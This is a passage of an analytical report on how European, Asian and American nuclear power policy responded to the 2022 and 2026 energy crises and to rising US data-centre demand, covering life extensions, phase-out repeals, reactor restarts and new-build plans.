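The separate rules for prescribing controlled drugs by telehealth give better evidence of what users can do. Since 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration has let doctors prescribe these drugs, such as stimulants for attention disorders, without first seeing the patient in person. In early 2023 it proposed to restore much of the old requirement. It received more than 38,000 comments, many from patients and doctors who objected, and kept the emergency rule instead. The fourth extension of that rule runs to the end of 2026.

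The number of users cannot fully explain why telehealth and vaccines fared differently. By 2023 about a quarter of Medicare patients used telehealth in a year, while more than 40% of Americans over 65 took the 2024–25 COVID-19 vaccine. But patients and clinics notice at once when a telehealth appointment is lost, while few people can tell that a vaccine has kept them out of the hospital. Telehealth also had users in both parties, and nobody had been forced to use it. Regular users probably helped preserve the emergency telehealth rules, but hospitals and doctors also lobbied for them, and opposition was much weaker than it was to vaccines.

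## European nuclear policy after two energy crises, 2022–2026

In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it cut its pipeline deliveries to the EU by about 80 billion cubic meters (bcm) that year. Gas became expensive, and so did electricity, because in European power markets the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all the others, and that plant often burns gas. The table gives approximate yearly averages for the Dutch gas benchmark and for German wholesale electricity.

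| Year | Gas, € per MWh | Electricity, € per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 40 |
| 2021 | 45 | 95 |
| 2022 | 125 | 235 |
| 2023 | 40 | 95 |
| 2024 | 35 | 80 |
| 2025 | 35 | 90 |

The European gas price peaked at nearly €340 per megawatt-hour in late August 2022. The worst of the shock was over within a year, but gas and electricity still cost about twice as much in 2025 as in 2019.

The second crisis began in early 2026, when war in Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil from the Gulf, about 27 days of world consumption, and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). The gas loss was smaller than Russia's cut in 2022, and importers worldwide shared it. But Europe had replaced much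 of its Russian gas with liquefied gas that arrives by ship, so it had to compete for the remaining cargoes.

Energy inflation in Belgium reached 10.6% in April (Turki, 2026, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*). In Germany, gasoline, diesel and jet fuel prices jumped in the spring, and the war was still pushing up gas prices in late August.

In response to the two crises, governments committed themselves to nuclear power to very different degrees. Some made statements or ordered studies, while others repealed a ban or extended the life of a reactor. The firmest results are a final investment decision, when a project's owners commit the money to build, and electricity from a reactor that would otherwise have been shut or never built.

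### Belgium

A 2003 Belgian law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Belgium had seven reactors and planned to close the last two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, in 2025. In March 2022 the government decided to keep those two running for another ten years. The coalition included two green parties, but its founding agreement allowed about 2 GW of nuclear capacity to stay open if the power supply looked insecure, and the two reactors together have almost exactly that capacity.

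The owner, the French company Engie, had stopped preparing for an extension and did not want to carry the risk alone. Engie and the Belgian state did not reach a final agreement until December 2023. The state took a half share in the two reactors and guaranteed part of their revenue. It also accepted responsibility for the waste from all seven reactors in return for €15 billion.

Belgium went on closing its other five reactors. Doel 3 shut in September 2022, weeks after gas prices peaked, and Tihange 2 followed in January 2023. Parliament repealed the phase-out law on May 15, 2025, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. Two more still closed later that year, so the repeal had not yet added any electricity.

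The repeal also depended on a change of government. The two green parties had accepted the ten-year extension but opposed scrapping the phase-out (Inayatullah, 2025, *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan*). They left office in February 2025, when Bart De Wever's conservative-led coalition took over. The extension is therefore the clearer case of need outweighing an objection.

On April 30, 2026, two months into the Hormuz crisis, the Belgian government signed a letter of intent to buy all seven reactors from Engie and take on their staff and waste liabilities. The letter commits Belgium only to negotiate. Its most useful part may be the plan to suspend dismantling at the five closed reactors, which would keep a restart possible.

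### Germany

Germany had decided in 2011, after Fukushima, to close its reactors by the end of 2022, and three were still running when Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 the economy and environment ministries advised against keeping them open longer. The fuel was nearly used up, and new fuel would take more than a year to arrive. The plants had also skipped the full safety review due in 2019, because the law excused reactors that were about to close.

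By September the government was less sure. The economy minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens, proposed keeping two of the three reactors as an "emergency reserve" until spring. The Free Democrats, a coalition partner, wanted all three to run longer. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering all three to keep running until April 15, 2023, on the fuel they already had. From January 1 to April 15 they produced about 6.7 TWh, less than 2% of Germany's annual electricity.

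Since then, German politicians have often discussed nuclear power but changed little. In late 2024 the former operator E.ON ruled out a restart as uneconomical, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear plant operator rejects ideas to restart Germany’s reactors on economical grounds*. Friedrich Merz, then the opposition leader, said the chances of a restart were shrinking over time. In a poll published in April 2025, 55% of Germans favored reversing the policy. Merz became chancellor the next month, but Katherina Reiche, the new energy minister, ruled out a return to conventional reactors. She said companies doubted that any decision in favor of nuclear power would be permanent, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*.

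In January 2026, before the Hormuz crisis, Merz called the phase-out a "major strategic mistake" (Zimová's *German chancellor*, 2026). In March, with fuel prices rising, Reiche called it a "huge mistake" (World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*), but Merz said the same month that the phase-out could not be undone. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), Merz's junior partner, the Social Democrats, rejects nuclear power, so a reversal would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which Merz refuses to work. The other parties voted down an AfD motion to restart the last three reactors.

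In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible. They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return and would attract investors without subsidies. The managers admitted that the plants' owners had no interest under the present rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The owners' lack of interest makes the cost estimate hard to accept as it stands, since E.ON would gain from a profitable restart. But Reiche's remark suggests that the owners may be refusing because the next government might close the reactors, which would make even a profitable one a poor investment.

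Germany's last three reactors meanwhile received dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024, and work was under way in August 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026). That month Sepp Müller, a senior member of Merz's party, proposed running coal plants continuously until Germany had built new gas plants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Unionsfraktionsvize will Kohlekraftwerke anwerfen* (2026). Germany had also brought coal plants back from reserve in 2022. Coal still faces objections over its effect on the climate, but the plants were intact and their owners could start them within weeks or months.

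The debate was still open in late November 2026, when the expert council of R21, a German think tank, called for a stronger role for nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie*, 2026). No reactor had received permission to restart.

### Why Belgium and Germany went different ways

The condition of the reactors does not explain why Germany closed its last three while Belgium kept Doel 4 and Tihange 3. The German reactors entered service in 1988 and 1989, a few years after the two Belgian ones. Condition better explains which reactors Belgium kept. In 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which made those two poor candidates for an extension.

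The planned closing dates mattered a great deal, though less than German ministers suggested at the time. In February 2022 Germany had ten months left, while Belgium had more than three years, enough time to order fuel, finish safety work and negotiate with the owner. A lack of fuel limited what Germany could do in the first winter. But if ministers had ordered fuel in March 2022, the reactors could have returned to full output from about the autumn of 2023, so the decision not to buy any determined what happened after the first winter.

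Nuclear plant owners in both Belgium and Germany were reluctant to keep their reactors running. The Belgian government overcame this by taking on much of the risk, but no German government has made a comparable offer. S&P Global reported in November 2024 that Iberdrola and Endesa in Spain and Fortum in Finland were willing to extend the lives of their plants, while German utilities thought a reversal of the nuclear phase-out highly unlikely.

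Green parties were in government in both Belgium and Germany in 2022, so their presence alone cannot explain why the two countries' policies differed. The Belgian greens had signed a coalition agreement that allowed an exception to the nuclear phase-out. The German Greens had campaigned against nuclear power since their founding in 1980, and their coalition agreement had no such clause. By the time conservatives returned to power in Germany in 2025, the German reactors had been idle for two years and workers were dismantling them. The restart cost, R, had grown, and the conservatives still needed a coalition partner that opposed nuclear power.

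Of these causes, the coalition seems to have been decisive in 2022, and the short deadline made its choice easier to defend. By 2026, dismantling and the owners' distrust had become obstacles in their own right. A German majority for nuclear power would now have to overcome both, whereas in 2022 it would mainly have had to buy fuel.

### Sweden, the Netherlands, Italy, Denmark and Switzerland

Sweden has done the most to prepare for new reactors. The government elected in 2022 removed the rule limiting the country to ten reactors at three existing sites, effective January 2024. It then adopted state loans, guarantees and two-way contracts for difference, under which the state pays the owner when the market price is below an agreed level and the owner pays the state when it is above. *Brussels is edging towards pragmatism over nuclear energy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, suggested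 that perhaps only Sweden offered the support that private investors need.

The Dutch coalition parties agreed on two new reactors in December 2021, and the Netherlands has since studied sites and designs for them. Italy, which closed its last reactors after a 1987 referendum, moved in 2025 towards a law that would allow new ones. Neither had ordered a reactor by then.

In May 2025, two-thirds of the Danish parliament's members supported a study of newer reactor types. The study reopens the debate over nuclear power but does not lift the exclusion that parliament adopted forty years earlier. The energy minister, Lars Aagaard, wanted to know whether the new reactors were safe, where the waste would go and whether the authorities could handle an accident. Campaigners in the 1970s had asked largely the same questions.

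Swiss voters banned new reactors in 2017, and parliament is considering whether to lift the ban. Bulleri reported in *Nationalrat wieder am Zug* that the upper house refused in mid-2026 to postpone the decision and returned the matter to the lower house. Existing Swiss reactors may run for as long as the regulator considers them safe, so the ban affects only what can replace them when they wear out.

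### Spain

Spain has seven reactors, which generate about 20% of its electricity. Under a plan agreed in 2019, the first was to close in October 2027 and the last by 2035. In August 2026 the left-wing government let both units at Almaraz run until June 2030, about 32 months longer than planned for one and 20 for the other. At 90% of capacity, the two would produce around 34 TWh in those extra months, about two years of the plant's normal output.

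The ministry cited the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, called the extension "limited and temporary", and said the 2035 deadline still stood. According to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026), the nuclear regulator had already approved operation to June 2030 in a 2020 decision, and the owners had requested the extension in October 2025, before the Hormuz crisis. The crisis gave a government committed to closing the reactors a reason to grant that request.

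Spain's general election on November 29, 2026 may lead to a larger change. The conservative Popular Party came first but needs the far-right Vox to reach the 176 seats required for a majority (Alonso, 2026, *Feijoo wins election again as Vox surge reshapes path to Moncloa*). Both parties had promised in their manifestos to repeal the nuclear closure plan (Europa Press, 2026, *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto*), but they have yet to form a government, so repeal remains a pledge.

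Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that the election "by no means hinged on energy" and mentions housing costs and inflation as other concerns for voters. If Spain repeals the plan, the causes will be the energy crisis and an unrelated change of power.

### Japan and Taiwan

Japan had an advantage over Germany because many of the reactors that stopped after Fukushima were still intact. In August 2022 the government announced that it would speed up restarts, and a 2023 law lets reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time spent idle. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, several of them before 2022. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, days after its parliament changed the law to allow longer operation. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of those who voted supported restarting it, but turnout was too low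 for the result to count.

### Which steps a shock moved quickly

The table shows how long the main steps took. Times in the last two rows are counted from the start of the Hormuz crisis, and the others from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The table includes Britain, which had never banned nuclear power, as a recent European example of a final investment decision.

| Step | Kind of change | Months after the shock |
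|---|---|---|
| Belgium decided to keep two reactors | Life extension | 1 |
| Germany ran three reactors past their closing date | Electricity produced | 10 |
| Sweden voted to lift its limits on new reactors | Repealed ban | 21 |
| Belgium reached a final agreement with Engie | Life extension | 22 |
| Belgium repealed its phase-out law | Repealed ban | 39 |
| Denmark ordered a study | Study | 39 |
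| Britain and its partners committed to Sizewell C | Final investment decision | 41 |
| Belgium signed a letter of intent with Engie | Statement | 2 |
| Spain extended Almaraz | Life extension | 5 |

Governments acted fastest when they only had to let a running plant continue. Even then, Belgium decided in one month, but the contract took another 21 because someone had to accept the risk.

The Danish study was one of the easiest steps in the table but also one of the slowest, while Germany's extension of its reactors' operation took effect within a year even though a governing party opposed it. Germany had to act by a fixed date or lose electricity. Denmark had no reactors to lose, so its parliament had no deadline.

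New reactors could not help in either crisis. Britain had been preparing Sizewell C for more than a decade before the investment decision of July 2025, and the plant will not open until well into the 2030s. No reactor that European governments first proposed in response to the 2022 crisis will produce electricity this decade. Prices had fallen most of the way back by 2023, so anyone building for the next crisis has to believe that there will be one, which the events of 2026 made easier.

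### Whether policy was already turning

Several reversals began before the invasion. Al Jazeera's *No nuclear power ‘renaissance’ as Europe wrestles energy crisis* lists Poland's plan for six reactors in September 2021, the Dutch plan for two that December, and French President Emmanuel Macron's announcement of six in February 2022, days before the war. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the war had mostly reinforced existing trends in countries that already favored nuclear power, and slowed phase-outs in some that did not.

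Need may help explain even the nuclear plans that preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gas prices had tripled in 2021, and the Dutch parties, who made their plan after the shortage began, said they wanted to depend less on imported gas. Climate policy had also been raising the value of low-carbon power for years. France and Poland may well have gone ahead without the invasion.

Belgium's extension is the strongest evidence that the shock itself changed policy. In March 2022, a government that included two anti-nuclear parties changed its own timetable within weeks of the shock, and it is hard to think of another reason for it to do so then. Spain's extension is similar but weaker evidence, because the owners had already applied. The Swedish and Belgian repeals are weaker evidence still, because both followed elections that changed the government.

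### Waste, cost and safety

None of the governments that changed course has answered the objection about waste. Belgium moved the liability from Engie to the state, but that does not settle where the waste will go. Germany's plan for a repository at Gorleben failed after decades of protest. In the Bundesumweltministerium's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), Schneider, a Social Democrat, pointed out that wind and solar power produce no radioactive waste and argued that even small reactors would take money from better uses.

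The overruns at Olkiluoto and Flamanville have strengthened the cost objection to new plants. According to CEPS, similar delays would do more financial damage today than they did to projects approved in the 2000s. Sizewell C is estimated to cost £38 billion for 3.2 GW, or nearly £12,000 per kW, before any overrun. Small reactors might eventually cost less, but Markus Krebber, who runs RWE, Germany's largest power producer, told Politico that no supplier would commit to a fixed price and construction time. Extending the lives of existing plants avoids most of these costs.

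Owners made European plants safer after Fukushima, and regulators checked the reactors whose operating lives governments chose to extend. But Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and fighting continued around it. Greenpeace cited this as evidence of a danger that no reactor design removes. The war raised B by making gas scarce, and it raised W by showing what can happen to a reactor in a war zone. In western Europe, the rise in B was evidently larger.

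The first crisis also weakened the claim that nuclear power guarantees a secure supply. Corrosion, maintenance and hot weather shut down much of France's fleet in 2022, and France, which usually exports electricity, had to import it. Al Jazeera reported that EU utilities bought about 20% of their natural uranium and 26% of their enrichment from Russia in 2020. This dependence is less dangerous than dependence on Russian gas because nuclear fuel is easier to store and other suppliers exist, but replacing Russian enrichment takes years.

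### The IEA's scenarios

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA expects the Hormuz crisis to strengthen the return of nuclear power "in an echo of the 1970s". It found nearly 90 GW of new capacity under construction mid-year, the most for more than 35 years. More than 50 countries have plans or targets for nuclear power. The agency also mentions growing electricity demand, including from data centers, so it does not attribute the whole change to the crisis.

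The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses three scenarios to work out what would follow from different sets of policies. The first assumes only policies already in force, the second adds those that governments have announced in some detail, and the third works backwards from the goal of net-zero emissions in 2050. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, stressed that none of them is a forecast. World nuclear capacity was 420 GW in 2024.

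| Scenario | 2035, GW | 2050, GW | Average growth a year, 2024–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 583 | 825 | 2.6% |
| Stated policies | 592 | 886 | 2.9% |
| Net zero by 2050 | 734 | 1,203 | 4.1% |

The IEA raised its projections of nuclear capacity from the year before. The net-zero figure for 2050 rose by 11%, from 1,079 GW. The size of the revisions to the other two scenarios is uncertain, because World Nuclear News gives the same earlier figure for both, 728 GW, which may be a mistake. Much of the increase is in China and the United States, so the revision is poor evidence about Europe, where lifetime extensions delay a decline in capacity and few new reactors are under construction.

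Even in the lowest scenario, nuclear capacity would have to grow by 163 GW between 2024 and 2035. If every reactor now under construction opened by then and no old one closed, the world would still be about 70 GW short. Builders would have to start building that much more capacity within the next few years and finish on time, which European and American builders have rarely done. Two further cases cover the crisis itself. One adds measures that governments are considering but have not formally proposed, and the other is a test of whether the world could manage without shipments through the strait.

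## Climate targets, data centres and American nuclear power, 2018–2026

Two needs raised the value of nuclear power in the United States. First, states and then Congress wanted to cut carbon emissions, so they paid to keep reactors open that would otherwise have closed. Then, from about 2023, data centers pushed up demand for electricity, and technology companies offered long-term contracts for reactors that had already closed. The Hormuz crisis mattered less than in Europe because the United States exports gas.

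### Paying to keep reactors open

Cheap shale gas had made many American reactors unprofitable by the mid-2010s. When one closed, gas plants usually supplied much of the missing power, so some states with climate targets began paying nuclear owners for carbon-free electricity. New York and Illinois adopted this policy in 2016. New Jersey followed in 2018 with about $300 million a year, and in September 2021 Illinois rescued more reactors just before the first were due to close.

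Ohio's legislators approved about $150 million a year in subsidies for two reactors in 2019. Prosecutors later showed that the company behind the plants had funneled some $60 million to the speaker of the Ohio House, and the state repealed the subsidies in 2021. Pennsylvania's legislators also considered a subsidy in 2019 but never passed it, and Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed that September.

California postponed the closure of its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, after a power shortage. The utility PG&E had agreed with environmental groups and unions in 2016 to close the plant when its licenses ran out in 2024 and 2025. Opponents had long pointed to the earthquake faults nearby. In August 2020 a heat wave caused rolling blackouts, partly because demand stayed high after sunset, when solar panels stop producing. Two years later the legislature voted by a large majority to keep both reactors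 open until 2029 and 2030, and offered a loan of up to $1.4 billion. The earthquake objection still stood, but California now feared both blackouts and the emissions from replacing about 9% of its electricity with gas.

The federal tax credits of August 2022 made state rescues less necessary. For an existing reactor whose owner meets certain wage rules, the credit per MWh from 2024 to 2032 is, before adjustment for inflation,

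credit = $15 − 0.8 × (price − $25)

when the plant sells its power for between $25 and $43.75. Below $25 the owner gets the full $15, and above $43.75 nothing. At a price of $30 the credit is $11 and total income $41. At $40 the credit is $3 and total income $43. The owner's income therefore hardly changes over a wide range of prices, which removes much of the risk that had closed plants in the 2010s. Unit 1 closed a little over four years before the credit began. Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar power in 2025 but kept this one.

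In December 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States, made a non-binding climate pledge to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. Tripling would bring capacity to roughly 1,200 GW, close to the level in the IEA's net-zero scenario and about 300 GW more than in its scenario based on announced policies.

### Demand starts growing again

American power plants generated about the same amount of electricity each year from 2010 to 2020, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025). More efficient lights, appliances and factories offset population and economic growth. The figures below for 2025 to 2027 come from the agency's October 2026 forecast, which Folha de S.Paulo published in *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026).

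| Year | US electricity use, billion kWh |
|---|---|
| 2010 | about 3,890 |
| 2020 | about 3,860 |
| 2023 | about 4,000 |
| 2025 | 4,195 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 4,288 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 4,356 |

If the forecast is right, electricity demand will have risen four years in a row for the first time since 2007. EIA (2026) named large computing centers as the main driver. In January it expected growth of 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, but its October figures imply 2.2% and 1.6%. A hot summer also contributed to growth in 2026, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

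Data centers still use a small share of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated their use at 76 billion kWh in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023, or 4.4% of national use. It projected between 325 billion and 580 billion for 2028, an increase of 30 to 81 billion kWh a year. Total US use is growing by about 89 billion kWh a year between 2023 and 2027, so data centers could account for between a third and nine-tenths of the growth. Anyone building a power plant for them has to guess how much electricity they will need.

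Three closed reactors are returning to service. At 90% of capacity, they would produce about 18 billion kWh a year, a fifth of the growth expected in 2026 alone. In the October forecast, the country's nuclear output stays roughly steady through 2027.

### How a contract makes a restart pay

A power purchase agreement gives the owner less reason to wait, and it also lets the owner borrow more. Suppose a restarted plant will produce 5 million MWh a year at a running cost of $35 per MWh, and the market price could turn out to be either $40 or $80. A cautious lender assumes the lower price, which leaves $25 million a year for repaying debt. At 6% interest over 20 years, this supports a loan of about $290 million. If a buyer instead agrees to take the whole output at a fixed $60, the average of the two prices, the plant has $125 million a year for repaying debt, enough for a loan of about $1.4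 billion. In practice lenders want a safety margin, but the contract still determines whether a bank will finance the project.

Technology companies can also afford to pay more than the average price for electricity. A data center that draws 1 GW may cost $40 billion or more, mostly for chips that become outdated within a few years. If it runs constantly, it uses about 8.8 million MWh a year. An extra $40 per MWh therefore adds about $350 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of building it. Leaving the chips idle for lack of power would cost far more. Analysts estimated in 2024 that Microsoft would pay more than $100 per MWh for power from Three Mile Island, well above the market price at the time.

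The same mechanism works in reverse. Two of the three plants now returning closed when a long contract ended.

### The three restarts

The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that no commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The table shows the latest reported status of the three American attempts to restart such reactors.

| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
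|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | May 2022 | September 2019 | August 2020 |
| Main buyer | Two rural cooperatives | Microsoft, 20 years | Google, 25 years |
| Federal loan, up to | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| License at closure ran to | 2031 | 2034 | 2034 |
| First target for restart | End of 2025 | 2028 | Around the end of 2028 |
| Latest target | No date from the owner | 2027 | Early 2029 |
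| Status | Fuel loaded, reactor not started | Repairs under way, license changes pending in late September | Federal approval pending in September |

**Palisades** is the furthest along. Climate and regional policy revived it, and data centers had little to do with it. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed the plant as a 15-year contract with a Michigan utility was ending. Holtec, which had bought the plant to dismantle it, sought federal money for a restart within weeks of the closure, well before technology companies were signing contracts for nuclear power. Michigan contributed $300 million to keep the jobs and the carbon-free power. The plant's power will go to Wolverine Power Cooperative and Hoosier Energy, which supply rural customers and were awarded more than $1.3 billion by the Department of Agriculture in 2024. Public money thus supports the restart as technology companies' contracts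 do at the other two plants.

Workers had to repair corroded tubes in the plant's steam generators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) returned the plant to operating status in August 2025. Holtec still missed its first target. It finished the last of the major projects only in the summer of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026), and began loading fuel at the end of August. In September a fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it. The NRC allowed Holtec to retrieve the assembly, and the project continued despite findings about safety in the work environment, as Combs reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026).

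Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in late October that Palisades would be running before the end of the year (Combs' *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, 2026). According to another report, he suggested late November, but Holtec gave no date (EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*, 2026). On November 30, the plant had all 204 fuel assemblies in place and the lid on the reactor vessel (World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Operators still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the cooling water, start the chain reaction, connect to the grid and raise the power in steps, so a December restart would leave little time to deal with another problem.

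Holtec expects the plant to run for at least 30 more years, but its existing license expires in 2031. Without an extension, the public money would pay for about four years of electricity.

Crane is the only one of the three whose target date has moved earlier, from 2028 to 2027. In July 2026 federal regulators said it was on track to produce power by the middle of 2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). The plant had also needed rights to deliver its power to a crowded grid, and in June another federal agency let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights from a plant in Philadelphia, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The NRC finished its environmental review on September 28. By then, World Nuclear News reported, Constellation had asked for one exemption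 and three license amendments so that the plant could operate again.

The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa closed because it lacked a buyer for its power. The utility that bought most of it paid NextEra, the plant's main owner, $110 million to end their contract five years early, because cheaper sources, including wind, would save Iowa customers about $300 million. The plant was due to close in October 2020, but a violent windstorm damaged it that August, and NextEra did not repair it for the two months that remained.

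NextEra has a contract to sell Google most of the power from Duane Arnold. Iowa's utilities commission authorized the project in June 2026, and the Department of Energy closed its loan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). The NRC still has to approve the restart. The reactor is due to reopen in early 2029, so its schedule has had less time to slip than that of Palisades.

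The federal loans come to $4.4 billion for 2.25 GW, or about $2,000 per kW. The full cost is higher because owners and states are paying too. But Vogtle 3 and 4 cost around $15,000 per kW, so a restart is much cheaper than a new reactor even if it goes badly over budget. Few other closed plants, though, are still intact enough to restart.

### V.C. Summer and the promised AP1000s

Finishing the two AP1000 reactors at V.C. Summer, in South Carolina, would be something between a restart and a new plant. Their owners abandoned them partly built in 2017. In December 2025 the state-owned utility Santee Cooper agreed to let the investment company Brookfield study whether to finish them. If Brookfield goes ahead, it will pay $2.7 billion in cash, and Santee Cooper hopes to keep a quarter of the plant.

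Brookfield has completed the first milestones and aims to make a final investment decision in the first quarter of 2028, according to Santee Cooper. News From The States' *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of March 2028. Brookfield can withdraw until then.

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order setting a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 97 GW today, and a nearer target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If none of today's reactors closes, reaching 400 GW would take 303 GW of new reactors in 24 years, or about 12.6 GW a year. The United States has completed two AP1000s so far, and would need to complete more than 11 a year, starting immediately, to meet that rate.

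In June 2026 the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts for up to ten AP1000 reactors, as World Nuclear News reported in *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). Few factories can forge a reactor vessel, and ordering such parts early could save up to three years. The department would make up to five loans, each for two reactors. For each pair, Westinghouse and a utility or energy company must each first commit $500 million. Westinghouse had letters of intent from seven possible partners.

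This tests intent better than the license applications of 2007 to 2009 did, because a utility has to put in half a billion dollars before it can borrow. But the utility is still committing only to buy parts, not to build a power station. Analysts at Capstone listed Entergy among the utilities in a position to benefit, according to Walton's *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* (2026). Entergy suspended its plans for two new reactors in 2009 and closed Palisades in 2022.

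Developers have also announced larger plans. The Nuclear Company proposed building up to six AP1000 reactors, with 6.6 GW of capacity, at a site in Kentucky, according to Patel's *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (2026). No company has announced a final investment decision for a new large American reactor since those for Vogtle and V.C. Summer.

### Small reactors and upgrades

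Technology companies have also backed small reactors, most of which would produce less than about 350 MW each. Developers hope to make them largely in factories to avoid the problems of large construction sites. Google agreed in 2024 to buy up to 500 MW from reactors designed by Kairos Power. Amazon invested in X-energy and wants more than 5 GW by 2039. Meta reached agreements in January 2026 that could support about 4 GW from TerraPower and Oklo.

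Most of these agreements depend on reactors that nobody has built. An earlier NuScale project in Idaho shows the risk. The expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per MWh, even after federal subsidies, and the utilities canceled the project in November 2023. TerraPower has got further than most, with a 345 MW plant under construction in Wyoming, although the engineering company Bechtel withdrew from the project in September 2026.

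Upgrades of existing reactors attract less attention but carry less risk. Owners can replace turbines, pumps and other equipment so a plant produces more power. Constellation and Google have a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW this way, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. In October 2026 the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of upgrades at eight plants, as Patel reported in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (2026). These upgrades probably overlap with those in the Google deal.

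### Promised and delivered capacity

The table counts each main American project at the furthest stage it has reached. It assumes 1.1 GW for each AP1000.

| Stage | Projects | Capacity, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Existing reactors, including Vogtle 3 and 4 | about 97 |
| Restarted and producing power | None | 0 |
| Being restored, with federal loans | Palisades, Crane, Duane Arnold | 2.25 |
| New power reactor under construction | TerraPower in Wyoming | 0.35 |
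| Federal loans offered on conditions | Up to ten AP1000s, Constellation's upgrades | 12.1 |
| Announced, large reactors | V.C. Summer, Kentucky | 8.8 |
| Announced, small reactors | Amazon, Google and Meta agreements | about 9.5 |

The last three rows add up to about 30 GW, but they may count four reactors twice. Westinghouse's ten reactors could include two in Kentucky and the two at V.C. Summer, which would lower the total to about 26 GW. Owners and developers are physically working on 2.6 GW, and the restarts have delivered nothing so far. If everything in the table were built and nothing closed, the country would have at most about 130 GW, less than a third of the 2050 goal. The table leaves out vaguer announcements, which would raise the announced total but not the amount under construction.

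Other kinds of power plant are growing much faster than nuclear power. Developers planned to add a total of 86 GW of capacity in 2026, mostly solar power and batteries, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). A reactor produces perhaps four times as much electricity per GW as a solar farm, but the gap in new capacity is far larger.

### Supporters and skeptics

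According to the *Executive Summary* (2026) of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, governments' ambitions together are enough to triple world nuclear capacity by 2050, but the industry would eventually have to build about six times as fast as it does now. In 2025, eleven reactors started construction, three connected to the grid and seven shut permanently. Of the eleven new projects, nine were in China and two in Russia, and neither country was among the original signatories of the pledge to triple capacity.

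Supporters of restarting closed plants argue that the plants have worked before and could supply power relatively quickly, as Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press. For new reactors, the industry cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers study, which found that building ten AP1000s could add $92.8 billion to GDP. This is weak support, because construction spending counts towards GDP whether or not the electricity is worth the money.

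In *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2026), calculated that the United States, Britain and France would together need 330 GW of new capacity to triple their own fleets. He found that by June 30, 2026, the pledge had produced one final investment decision, for the two reactors at Sizewell C, which will provide 3.2 GW, or about 1% of the 330. He called the American loan program "just theatre". For the first half of 2026, he counted two reactors connected to the grid and three starting construction, all in China, and no investment decisions anywhere else.

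Quiggin's count of one is slightly too low. A reader pointed to Darlington in Ontario, where the province approved a small reactor in May 2025. Quiggin replied that he had counted Ontario under the previous year and considered the project a financial disaster. That explains its absence from his 2026 tally, but the decision belongs in the longer count because Canada signed the pledge in 2023. The extra 300 MW changes the total little. Quiggin was right that Palisades had missed several deadlines, but the plant has since loaded its fuel.

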